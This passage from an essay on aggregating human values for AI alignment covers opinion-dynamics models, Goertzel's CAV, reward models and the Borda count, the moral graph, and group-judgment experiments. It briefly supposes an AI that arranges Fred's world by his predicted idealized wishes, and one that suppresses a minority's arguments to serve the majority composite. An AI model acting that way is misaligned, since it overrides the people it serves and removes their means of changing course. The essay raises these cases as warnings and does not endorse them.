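| Reflect alone, then take a simple average | 0.45 |
| Reflect alone, then talk until they agree | 0.70 |
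| Take a simple average, then reflect | 0.78 |
| Talk with equal influence until they agree, then reflect | 0.78 |
| Talk with influence weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 until they agree, then reflect | 0.87 |

Both results are 0.78 because people who talk until they agree completely before reflecting carry a single view into reflection, just as they would under pooling first. Their conversation pools their views according to the influence weights. Joint reflection is therefore hard to tell apart from pooling first when everyone talks first and eventually agrees, except that a designer who pools first has to state the weights openly.

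The conversation matters even if the three people don't reach agreement before they reflect. A single round moves the second and third people from 0.4 to 0.60, past the midpoint, so their later reflection raises the weight they give animals instead of lowering it. If everyone reflects at that point and then goes on talking, they still end up at 0.87.

#### Where influence comes from

The first person has two thirds of the influence partly because the others listen to them and partly because they listen little in return. If the first person raised the weight on their own view from 0.8 to 0.9 and the others changed nothing, the first person's influence weight would rise from 2/3 to 0.8. If they ignored the others completely, it would rise to 1, and everybody would end up at the first person's initial view of 0.9. In this model, people gain influence by being stubborn, whether or not they are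 right.

People can also influence someone who never hears them. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the second of three people gives no weight to the third, but the first listens to both. The third person's starting view still makes up 4/11 of the second person's final view, because it reaches the second through the first. So a designer who decides which people meet doesn't fully control who influences whom.

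Influence is equal if and only if everyone receives the same total weight from the group, counting the weight they give themselves. In the animal example, the first person receives 1.6 and the others 0.7 each. Wolitzky explains that equality can be valuable because, if the starting views are independent and unbiased estimates of some truth, a growing group's final view approaches the truth only if every person's influence shrinks toward zero. But equal influence also stops people with better arguments from having more effect than people with worse ones, and giving better arguments more effect was a large part of the case for talking.

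Small changes in who listens to whom can change the result a lot. If the second and third persons each gave the first person's view a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.4, and divided the rest between themselves and each other, the group would agree on 0.48, which reflection lowers to 0.24. At a weight of 0.06, the group would agree on 0.52, which reflection raises to 0.76. I would not trust any simulation to measure people's attention that precisely, so in a case like this the AI should report a wide spread.

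The people in this model also ignore how they have already influenced each other. After the first round, the first person's view contains some of the second person's, and the second person then treats that part as new when averaging again. This is a mistake for factual beliefs because it counts the same evidence twice. It isn't clearly a mistake for tastes, since there may be no evidence to count, but nobody has shown that people's values change by repeated averaging.

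### Conversations that end in disagreement

Real people often talk for years without agreeing. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) describes several changes to the averaging model that can produce lasting disagreement.

One of them is to let positions harden over time. Suppose Fred never moves, and Steve gives Fred's view less weight in each round. If the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, Steve still ends up agreeing with Fred completely. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, he never gets more than halfway to Fred's view, however long they talk. So the AI can't always assume that people who still disagree would agree if they talked for longer.

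Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen introduced another change, in which a person's view in each round is partly their starting view and partly what they take from the conversation. The group usually doesn't reach full agreement unless the people who keep giving weight to their starting views agreed at the start. If the three people in the animal example each give half the weight to their starting view, they settle at about 0.84, 0.53 and 0.53. Reflection then raises all three, and their average becomes 0.81. But if they give it 60%, the second and third people settle just below 0.5, reflection lowers their views, and the average is only 0.47, almost the same as if each person's views had been idealized separately.

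#### Listening only to people nearby

In the bounded-confidence model, which Hegselmann and Krause study most closely, each person gives equal weight to everyone whose views lie within a certain distance of their own and ignores everyone else.

The first person in the animal example is 0.5 away from the other two. If the bound is 0.3, people who disagree are too far apart to listen to each other, so the conversation changes nobody's views. Reflecting and then averaging gives 0.45, the same as separate idealization. If the bound is 0.5 or more, all three people adopt the average of their views in the first round, and reflection then takes them to 0.78, the same as pooling first. A designer who asks for joint reflection could therefore get the same answer as either of the other two procedures, depending on how open-minded the people are.

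Someone in between can prevent the split. If a fourth person starts at 0.65 and the bound stays at 0.3, that person is within reach of all the others. After one round the views are about 0.78, 0.59, 0.48 and 0.48, close enough for everyone to hear everyone else. In the next round they agree on 0.58, and reflection raises this to 0.79. But if all four reflect before they talk, they start at 0.95, 0.83, 0.2 and 0.2, and the two pairs are too far apart to hear each other.

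Without such a go-between, a split is permanent. Hegselmann and Krause explain that once a gap between opinions is wider than the bound and nobody is inside it, the people on either side never influence each other again. For up to four people, the group reaches agreement if and only if no such gap exists at the start. With five or more, a gap can also open while people are talking.

Their simulations of larger groups started with 625 random views between 0 and 1. In single runs, a bound of 0.01 left 38 separate views, a bound of 0.15 left two camps, and a bound of 0.25 led to agreement. Repeated runs showed the same general pattern. The two camps form even though nobody is hostile and everyone moves toward the people they hear. People at the extremes have neighbors on only one side, so they move inward and gather in clusters. These clusters then attract people from the middle until the middle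 is empty.

The result also shifts if people will consider views farther from their own in one direction than in the other. Hegselmann and Krause found that the group then moves toward the side people are more open to. For example, if people took demanding moral views more seriously than relaxed ones, a long conversation could make everyone stricter without anyone offering a new argument.

Idealization might widen the bound for factual beliefs, since a well-informed person has little reason to ignore a claim just because it is surprising. It is less clear that idealization would widen the bound for values, since Fred may understand a sadist perfectly and still decide, on reflection, that the sadist's wishes should have no effect on his own.

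### Would idealized people avoid the faults of groups?

Baum doubts that group deliberation would tend to give better results than solitary thought. Groups are prone to groupthink, in which members stop questioning a shared view, and they tend to favor their own members over outsiders. He also observes that people working largely alone wrote much of the most distinguished moral philosophy.

The point about philosophers is weaker than it looks because, although they worked alone, they had teachers, read their rivals and answered critics. We also tend to remember the solitary thinkers who succeeded. Baum warns that philosophers can follow an intuition to an extreme conclusion. His example is David Benatar, who argues that bringing people into existence can harm them but can't benefit them, so it is wrong to have children and humanity should die out. Baum considers this a case where idealization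 made someone's values worse. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, a paper on Rawls's method, argues that the public's judgments about particular cases are better than philosophers' because prior commitment to a principle hasn't tainted them.

His point about groups is harder to answer. An obvious reply is that groupthink and favoritism are faults of ordinary people that idealized people would avoid. Experiments can measure these faults only in groups of ordinary people. The reply works for some causes of groupthink. If Fred keeps quiet because he fears ridicule, and wishes he were braver, the extrapolated Fred should speak up.

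But people can also follow one another into error even when nobody is timid or irrational. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each person working alone would get it right 60% of the time. They announce their answers in turn, without their reasons. Once one answer is two votes ahead, the next person should adopt it even if their own evidence points the other way, and so should everyone after that. The group then settles on the right answer only about 69% of the time, however large it is, compared with 98% for a majority of 101 independent voters. People can avoid this problem by sharing their evidence as well as their conclusions, so the reply depends on how the designer organizes the conversation as well as on how good the people are.

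Idealization may not remove favoritism. If Fred favors his neighbors because he wrongly believes that foreigners are dishonest, he will stop once he learns the truth. But if he simply cares more about his neighbors, he has made no factual mistake, and he may want to stay that way. A conversation among neighbors could strengthen the attachment.

The reply also assumes that people are already idealized when they start talking. Under joint reflection, talking is part of how they improve, so they start with most of their present faults, and an early quarrel or admiration for one person may shape everything that follows. The AI could remove the worst faults before anyone meets, but it would then be idealizing people separately first, with the risk that they become too different to listen to one another.

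#### Persuasiveness

Even people without these faults would probably differ in how persuasive they are. The AI could give everyone the same knowledge and speed of thought, but they would still differ in charm, patience and how much they want to convert others. Suppose one person in a group of ten is a missionary, and the other nine believe in leaving people alone. Each of the nine gives the missionary's view a weight of 0.1, and the missionary gives their nine views a combined weight of 0.01. In DeGroot's model, the missionary's influence weight is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%. The missionary needn't lie, threaten anyone or interrupt, so the conversation could meet all four of Habermas's conditions, including an equal chance to speak, without giving everyone equal influence.

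Whether this is a problem depends on why the nine listen. If the missionary has noticed something they had all missed, they should change their minds. On a factual question, the AI could check whether the people who persuade others also tend to be right. But on a question of value, it may have no known answers to check against, in which case it can't easily tell a persuasive person from a wise one.

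One possible test is for the AI to run the conversation again with somebody else making the same argument in different words, and count only the changes of mind that still occur. This would filter out much of the effect of charm and fame, but also some of what people can learn only from one another. A former slave's account of slavery may move Fred partly because the speaker lived through it, and Fred might be right to respond differently to the same words from an actor.

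## Combining present values first

Combining people's present values first requires no simulated conversation, so a charming missionary gains no advantage. The AI can then refine the combined values or act on them as they are. Of the three procedures, this is also the closest to how developers already train AI systems on human feedback.

### Coherent aggregated volition

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a simpler alternative to CEV in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010). Its basic unit is a "gobs", short for goal and belief set. Goertzel keeps goals and beliefs together because many goals make sense only given certain beliefs. A person can hold several such sets to different degrees, and a set may contradict itself. The AI searches for a single set that does well on four criteria:

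- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, meaning that a short description captures it.
- It is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold.
- Evidence supports the beliefs in it.

Coherent aggregated volition (CAV) combines people's beliefs as well as their values, so it can help the five people who all wrongly think the diamond is in box A, whereas a vote on boxes can't. Suppose the AI scores each possible set of values and beliefs from 0 to 1 on how similar it is to what people now hold and how well the evidence supports it. The set "we want the diamond, and it is in box A" gets 1 for similarity and 0 for evidence. Changing the belief to box B lowers similarity to 0.5 and raises evidence to 1. The AI prefers the corrected set if evidence gets more than a third of the weight. If evidence gets less, the AI keeps the mistake because everyone shares it.

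Goertzel leaves several settings open, including that weight and how to average similarity. With a plain average of distances, the AI can largely ignore a small group whose views are far from everyone else's, while averaging the squared distances gives more weight to the people whom the composite fits worst. Goertzel considers the open settings an advantage because different groups could argue for different choices, and he suspects that CEV would have just as many if anyone stated it as precisely.

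#### Why drop idealization?

Goertzel adapts Yudkowsky's murder example. In his version, Fred wants to marry Susie and says it is because she is smart and sexy. The AI finds that she reminds him of his mother, and that he would be disgusted by the marriage if he felt less of this attraction. The reasoning that excluded the murder from Fred's volition would therefore exclude the marriage too. Goertzel would be extremely wary of any being that imposed such a conclusion on him, and he expects most people to feel the same. He instead uses "volition" for what a person actually chooses, so by his definition Fred's volition includes both killing Steve and marrying Susie.

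The example of Fred's marriage is a better argument against acting on an idealized wish than against working out what that wish is. An AI could predict that Fred will regret the marriage and still leave the decision to him. Yudkowsky's rule that distance reduces a wish's weight supports the same distinction.

Goertzel also worries about spread, and adds that present Fred might not recognize any of his possible future selves as himself. He argues that part of being Fred is finding out for himself that he loves Susie for the wrong reasons, and that an AI that works this out first and arranges his world accordingly deprives him of that discovery. CAV would summarize humanity as it is now and change as humanity changes.

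Goertzel also has some experimental evidence. In a probabilistic reasoning system, he tried to repair inconsistent sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time. The result was sometimes very far from the original set, even when there was a consistent set close to the original. He concedes that this isn't quite what CEV does. The experiment counts against step-by-step repair as a way of removing contradictions, but not against idealization in general, which is meant to allow large changes from people's current values.

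#### What the composite inherits

Goertzel expects CAV to inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) illustrates why with the example of Bob, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. CEV leaves the desire out because of Bob's aspiration, while CAV leaves it out because few people share it and it doesn't fit a compact summary of human values.

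Suppose that most people are like Bob. CEV would still drop the desire, since each of them would disown it. CAV would have to drop either the desire or the aspiration to be consistent, but both would be widespread, and none of the four criteria favors the aspiration. The similarity criterion can also work against people who are ahead of their time, because the first person to object to a cruel custom is an outlier.

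As a partial remedy, Goertzel suggests counting only the goals and beliefs that people display in a reflective frame of mind, which would exclude those they display in a rage. He also favors teaching people to reflect before the AI summarizes their goals and beliefs. Both suggestions would idealize people's values slightly before combining them.

Commenting on the proposal, Ed Porter pointed out that the AI would need to know how important each goal is to the people who hold it. He also feared that powerful interest groups would shape the opinions the AI aggregates. Goertzel replied that human goals and beliefs are "pretty damn similar" compared with all possible ones, so a powerful AI could find something valuable in them even now. This doesn't answer the worry about manipulation, because successful propaganda makes people's beliefs more similar.

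Tim Tyler asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived before anyone could scan brains to find out what people want. Goertzel suggested that an AI with a general goal of pleasing people might develop the scanners itself. Tyler answered that this assumes the original problem of how to give the AI good goals has been solved.

### Coherent blended volition

Goertzel and Pitt found that people easily mistook coherent aggregated volition (CAV) for an average of everyone's views, so they renamed the core idea coherent blended volition. A blend combines the most essential elements of several views into something new. Suppose Fred wants a quiet park and Steve wants a concert ground. An average might be a park with half as many concerts, which suits neither of them, while a blend might be a park with a sunken stage that keeps the music in.

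Goertzel and Pitt would have people do the blending themselves. Their model is a method that helped to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa, in which people with opposing views explore possible futures together in detail. The participants come to understand one another, discussing concrete situations takes them beyond abstract slogans, and they may find combinations that neither side would have thought of alone. An AI might moderate the discussion, but the blend is acceptable only if every party agrees that it contains enough of the essence of their own view.

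This procedure lies between pooling first and joint reflection. It starts from present views and ends with one composite, but people change one another along the way. Unlike the simulated people in CEV, they are real and can refuse to go along. But the process is slow, and it can use only arguments that living people think of and understand. Goertzel and Pitt also admit that the internet now encourages nearly the opposite, since people write very short messages and talk mostly to those who agree with them.

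Requiring everyone to agree favors holdouts and also protects views that perhaps shouldn't survive. A defender of apartheid could truthfully say that racial hierarchy was the essence of his view, but a just settlement had to leave it out.

### Reward models trained on everyone's judgments

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a single score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that all the choices depend on one set of scores. Under this model, annotators choose an answer with score u over one with score w with probability e^u / (e^u + e^w).

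Fitting these scores is ordinary statistical estimation if annotators have the same preferences and sometimes make mistakes, but it is aggregation if they really disagree, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), developers still typically fit one score to the judgments of many annotators. The model must also predict judgments about requests and answers that no annotator has seen. It predicts what people like the annotators would say now, mistakes included, so this isn't idealization.

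#### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this method's scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each answer wins when people compare it with all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each answer any score, and annotators who compare every pair of answers equally often.

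Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a serious diagnosis, and it can answer frankly, answer vaguely or refuse. Ten people value the answers as follows, and each of them compares every pair:

| | Six people | Three people | One person | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Vague | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 13 |
| Refusal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The frank answer wins six of its ten comparisons with each of the other answers, for a total of 12. The vague answer wins four against the frank answer and nine against the refusal, for a total of 13. The reward model therefore ranks the vague answer first, although the frank answer has more than twice the average value and a majority prefers it to either alternative. The fitted scores imply that the vague answer beats the frank one 54% of the time, but it does so only 40% of the time. Siththaranjan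 and colleagues use equivalent numbers in their proof.

The vague answer wins because the data include comparisons with a refusal, which only one person ranks first. Without the refusal, the frank answer would win. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar case in which two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins seven comparisons and blue wins six, even though three of the five people like blue best.

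People can also exploit the rule. If two of the six who want frankness falsely claimed to prefer a refusal to a vague answer, the vague answer would have only 11 wins and the frank answer would come first.

#### What comparisons leave out

A developer can't just switch to averaging, because the comparisons show which answer people prefer but not by how much. Suppose Fred and Steve both value one answer at 0. If Fred values a second answer at 3 and Steve values it at −1, its average is 1 and it ranks above the first. If they value it at 1 and −3, its average is −1 and it ranks below. The comparisons are the same in both cases, because Fred prefers the second answer and Steve prefers the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such data.

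In another of their examples, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from rich families and would rather not read about grants for poor students. The reward model learns to leave the grants out, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poor students badly. Averaging would protect these students but also give fanatics more influence, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

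The problem is less severe if people's choices are somewhat random. Someone who only barely prefers one answer will often choose the other, so the share of votes partly reflects how strong people's preferences are. For such choices, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an upper limit on how much average value the Borda rule can lose. The limit depends on β, a number that is higher when people more reliably choose what they prefer. At β = 1, the best answer's average value is at most about 1.2 times that of the Borda winner. At β = 10, the limit is 25 times.

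Another option is to pool the judgments but keep a record of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer. They tested these on a mix of judgments about helpfulness and judgments about harm, without labeling which was which. On 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful behavior, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. Using the bottom of the estimated range as the score reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The test mixed two purposes rather than two groups of people, but a reward model faces the same problem when its data doesn't identify who made each judgment. Using the bottom of the range is also a choice, since it lets strong objections outweigh equally strong support.

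#### Fitting people separately

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a family of methods that use information about annotators to fit a reward model for each person or group. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), for instance, the developer learns a few shared reward functions and gives each annotator a personal mixture of them. If one function rewards frankness and another gentleness, Fred's model might be 80% the first and 20% the second. The resulting models are candidates for a jury, and later stages apply a democratic filter and adapt the jury. The models aren't fully separate because they share the same functions, so someone whose values resemble none of those functions will get a model that represents them badly.

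Pooling people's values destroys information that separate models would preserve. Suppose Fred ranks the uses of a valley as reserve, lake, farm, and Steve ranks them as farm, lake, reserve. The lake is the obvious compromise. If Fred instead ranks them as lake, reserve, farm, and Steve as farm, reserve, lake, the compromise is the reserve. In both cases every pairwise vote is a tie, so the AI can't determine from pooled comparisons which compromise to choose.

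Personalized models would also let an AI idealize Fred's values before combining them with Steve's, which is impossible with a single pooled model because it does not represent Fred's values separately. But personalizing the models does not itself idealize anyone's values, and the developer must still decide what to do with the different models. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats disagreement as part of what the target should specify, which leaves open what it means to align an AI to "the people" when they disagree.

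### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people what they value and which values they think improve on others. They reject averaging because people in different circumstances need different values, and because people learn, so the most popular value may be one that wiser participants have already outgrown.

In their study, a chatbot built on GPT-4 first interviewed each participant about what ChatGPT should consider when answering one of three requests. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do homework, and somebody asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. If a participant answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had attended to. The chatbot then wrote a values card, a short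 list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. The new value is wiser in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. If a majority said the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of viewpoints.

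PageRank, an algorithm originally used to rank web pages, then chooses which values to follow by passing each value's score along the arrows. Suppose 30 people judge value A wiser than value B, and five of the eight people asked to compare A with value D judge D wiser. A direct count favors A, but PageRank puts D first because A's score is passed on to D.

#### Results

The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and typically spent 15 minutes on the process. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented. Participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair.

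Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the values of people with expertise rose to the top of the ranking without anyone naming the experts. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". Its PageRank position rose as more judgments came in, but its position by direct votes fell slightly. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it concerns one value in one scenario, and only 22% of the 60 relevant conversations included that value.

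Each arrow also rests on few judgments. If 500 people each judge three stories, 100 arrows average at most 15 judgments each. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One could test this by giving other participants an equally convincing story about the opposite change.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which argues for richer descriptions of values in AI and institutions, contrasts the moral graph with voting on competing preferences. But each arrow in the graph depends on a majority vote, so the discursive dilemma can arise again. Suppose Fred and Steve judge B wiser than A, while Steve and Ana judge C wiser than B. Both arrows win by two votes to one, so the graph leads from A to C, although only Steve accepts both steps. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for the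 assumption that such judgments carry over from one step to the next, but say it needs more research.

### Who corrects the composite?

A widely shared mistake, or an agreement like the duelists', appears in the composite as consensus. CAV can correct a false belief if it gives evidence enough weight. A pooled reward model has more trouble correcting one because it learns from people's choices without their reasons. If annotators prefer an answer because they believe a false claim in it, the model learns to reward the claim. Values cards record what people attend to, but a majority can still misjudge which of two values is wiser.

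It is also unclear whose reflection should improve the composite. In the moral graph, participants supply part of the idealization procedure by voting on what counts as wiser, so the majority's present idea of wisdom guides the improvement. Goertzel relies on real people to grow wiser and on CAV to follow them. That may work while people remain free to learn. But if the majority wants to silence a sect, an AI that serves the composite might suppress the arguments that would have changed the majority's mind.

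On the other hand, people can check what goes into the composite. A participant can read her values card and say it is wrong, but she can't check a prediction of what she would think after fifty years of reflection. Baum and Slavkovik want an AI's moral decisions to be traceable to explicit justifications, open to challenge and responsive to new perspectives. The moral graph partly meets this standard, because anyone can trace a winning value back to what participants said. A pooled reward model does much worse, because finding the comparison that shaped an answer doesn't reveal why the annotator made it.

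Separate idealization could start from the same values cards as pooling first, so people could check the input either way. If the pooled values have been refined only a little, people can also recognize the output, but further refinement reduces this advantage. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could extend the moral graph with new values and arrows for people to check. Each step might then look wise to people today, even though they would reject the value at the end of a long chain if they saw it first. Asking them about that last value first would catch this, but it would also block any improvement that people can appreciate only after living by the values in between.

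## Experiments on people judging alone and in groups

Psychologists have run experiments in which people answer a question alone, learn what others think and answer again. These are small substitutes for a direct comparison of separate and joint idealization, which is impossible because it would require giving people decades of extra reflection. Averaging the first answers is a rough counterpart of separate idealization. Joint reflection has two possible counterparts, because a discussion can produce both a group answer and a set of revised private answers, and these may differ. A good experiment also includes people who answer twice without any contact, since people may change their answers on a second attempt anyway.

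### Questions with a right answer

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich estimate the answers to six questions about geography and crime, five times each. The students sat in separate cubicles, 12 to a session, and did not talk. On two questions they saw no one else's answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everybody's answers. The researchers paid only for accuracy, so the students gained nothing by conforming.

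Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates much more alike but didn't significantly reduce the group's error. Almost nothing changed on the questions they answered without this information. The students became more confident as their estimates converged.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the right answer is 100, Fred guesses 80 and Steve guesses 140. Their average is 110. If both men then adopt the average, the size of Fred's error falls from 20 to 10 and Steve's from 40 to 10, but the error of the group's average is still 10. An outsider who saw the first two guesses would think the answer might lie anywhere between 80 and 140, a range that includes the right answer. An outsider who saw two seemingly independent reports of 110 would be more confident in an answer that is wrong.

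*Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* fits the first half of this example. People in groups of six estimated proportions, and their median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 on a 100-point scale after one round of influence, then to 9.8 after a second. Influence can therefore make individuals more accurate even when it doesn't improve their average.

How accurate the Zurich students were at the start depended heavily on the averaging rule. These are the results for their first estimates on four of the questions:

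| | True value | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometer in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 |
| Length of the Swiss-Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 |
| New immigrants to Zurich | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 |
| Murders in Switzerland in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 |

A few enormous guesses pull the ordinary average far too high, while the geometric average reduces their effect. Lorenz and colleagues judged the group by its geometric average but showed the students the ordinary one because they would understand it more easily. The group's error fell slightly when students saw averages, partly by luck, because the averages they saw were too high and pulled up estimates that were mostly too low.

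#### Who is at the center

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to three conditions. In a decentralized network, everyone saw answers from the same number of people. In a centralized network, some people were connected to many more others and so had far more influence. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's. The questions were similar to trivia, such as how many gumballs were in a jar.

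In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) reports that social influence reliably improved the group's average in decentralized networks, while in centralized ones the group's accuracy depended only on how accurate the central people were. So letting people see one another's answers does not inevitably cause the harm that Lorenz and colleagues found.

DeGroot's model of repeated averaging can explain how equally connected people improve their average, since people who are further from the truth may give up more of their own view. Suppose Fred correctly guesses 100 and keeps 80% of his own view in each round, while Steve guesses 160 and keeps half of his. They will eventually agree on about 117, which is closer to the truth than their initial average of 130. This works only if people who know more also change their views less.

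Decentralized networks don't always have the advantage. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people in 99 groups. They found that decentralized influence worked better when first estimates followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, but centralized influence worked better when a few estimates were extremely high.

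Suppose five people guess 50, 80, 100, 120 and 1,000, and the truth is 100. The average is 270. If one person chosen at random instead gets a third of the influence, and the rest is divided equally among all five, the group's answer depends on who is chosen. With any of the first four, it falls to between 197 and 220, which is closer to the truth. With the fifth, it rises to 513. Centralizing influence therefore reduces the error in four cases out of five and more than doubles it in the other. In their theoretical analysis, Almaatouq and colleagues count how often one structure beats the other, and they note that a different measure of success could favor a different structure. For an AI that gets only one attempt, the size of the worst error may matter more than how often a structure does better.

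#### Many small discussions

People mostly exchanged numbers in these experiments, but Navajas and colleagues (2018) let participants talk. They divided a live audience into groups of five and asked each group to agree on answers to factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. In a talk transcribed on Amara, Mariano Sigman, one of the researchers, reports that the average of the groups' answers was much more accurate than the average of everybody's opinions before the debate. The paper's title states that a small number of debates can outperform a large crowd.

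Sigman's explanation is that people in each group could correct one another, while the groups stayed independent, which preserved a diversity of opinion. That would avoid the problem in Zurich, where all 12 people in a session influenced one another. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of talking, because the group answers also came later and from people who had already thought about the question.

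A newer study, led by neuroscientist Federico Barrera-Lemarchand, also suggests that the content of the conversation matters. According to ScienceAlert, groups were more accurate when they worked through a problem together than when they pooled their first guesses. If so, experiments in which people see only one another's numbers may underestimate how much discussion can improve accuracy.

### Dilemmas about breaking a rule

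Moral questions have no true value to check answers against, so researchers usually measure whether groups answer differently from individuals, and in which direction. Many use dilemmas in which somebody breaks a moral rule to benefit more people. Psychologists call a participant's approval of this a utilitarian judgment.

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, ran two such experiments with German speakers. In one dilemma, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany. Publishing the evidence would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs, so the journalist ignores it. Participants rated decisions like the journalist's from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable).

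The first experiment had 73 participants in 16 groups of four or five. Everyone rated 16 dilemmas alone. Each group then discussed eight of them, for up to three minutes each, and agreed on a rating for each, after which everyone rated all 16 alone again. Keshmirian's dissertation, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), reports that the groups' ratings were more utilitarian than the private ones. The odds of a higher rating were about 45% greater for a group than for its members alone.

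The shift disappeared when people judged alone again. Their ratings were no more utilitarian than before the discussion, and it made no difference whether their group had discussed the dilemma. The data were about 16 times as likely if private judgments had stayed the same as if they had changed. People had agreed to group ratings they didn't necessarily accept themselves.

The second experiment, with 70 people on video calls, is less clear. The average rating was 3.87 before discussion, 4.11 for the groups and 4.01 in private afterwards. Only the difference between the first two figures was statistically significant, and it was small, at about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The experiment had only a 62% chance of detecting a difference between the group ratings and the later private ones. The groups also discussed every dilemma, so there were no undiscussed dilemmas for comparison.

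The first experiment separates two versions of joint reflection that a designer could easily confuse. If the AI adopts the consensus people reach together, its target is more utilitarian than the average of their separate judgments. If it instead lets them talk and then asks each person privately, the discussion makes no difference. The formula for joint reflection uses the second version, because J returns a set of values for each person.

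#### Why would groups approve more often?

Keshmirian favors the explanation that being in a group reduces the stress of approving of breaking a rule. If better arguments had persuaded people, they should have kept their new view when they judged alone again. Participants in the second experiment did report less stress after the group discussion than after judging alone the first time. But they reported even less after judging alone the second time, when their ratings were slightly less utilitarian than the group's. Keshmirian suggests that the calming effect carried over, but if so, the utilitarian judgments should have carried over too.

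A later test, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used a mathematical model to separate three possible causes: groups might care more about consequences, care less about moral rules, or be less reluctant to act at all. Groups were more sensitive to consequences but no less sensitive to rules and no less reluctant to act. This fits poorly with the idea that people in groups simply feel freer to break a rule.

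Other experiments find a shift in the opposite direction. In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, adults chose the utilitarian option less often in groups than alone. Adolescents chose it about equally often in both settings, because about as many switched from acting to not acting as switched the other way. Their average therefore doesn't show the group's effect on individual adolescents.

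The direction of the shift may depend on the dilemmas, the culture, the participants' ages or how the group has to decide, and these studies differ in too many ways to say which. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether groups of language models show the same shift. At least for people, a designer can't average separate judgments and add a standard correction for the effect of judging in a group.

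### Small groups looking for agreement

The largest of the moral experiments took place at two public events. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) analyzed answers from 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. Participants rated controversial actions from 0 to 10, such as an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy or parents smothering a crying baby to save the rest of the family from soldiers. They also rated their confidence in each answer. They then formed groups of three and had two minutes per case to agree on a rating, with no reward for agreeing. In Buenos Aires, they rated the cases alone again afterward.

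Opinions were far apart to begin with. Depending on the case, between 34% and 56% of people chose 0 or 10. Groups were less likely to agree when their members' ratings were further apart, and more likely to agree when the people at the extremes were unsure and the person in the middle was confident. Navajas and colleagues call confident people in the middle "confident grays".

The middle person also had more influence on the group's rating than anyone else, and more than either a simple average or a confidence-weighted average would give them. They resemble the go-between in the bounded-confidence example, who was close enough to both sides for each to listen. But the researchers didn't assign confidence at random. People who were sure of a moderate view may also have listened better or thought more about the case, so giving an unsure moderate more confidence might not help a group agree.

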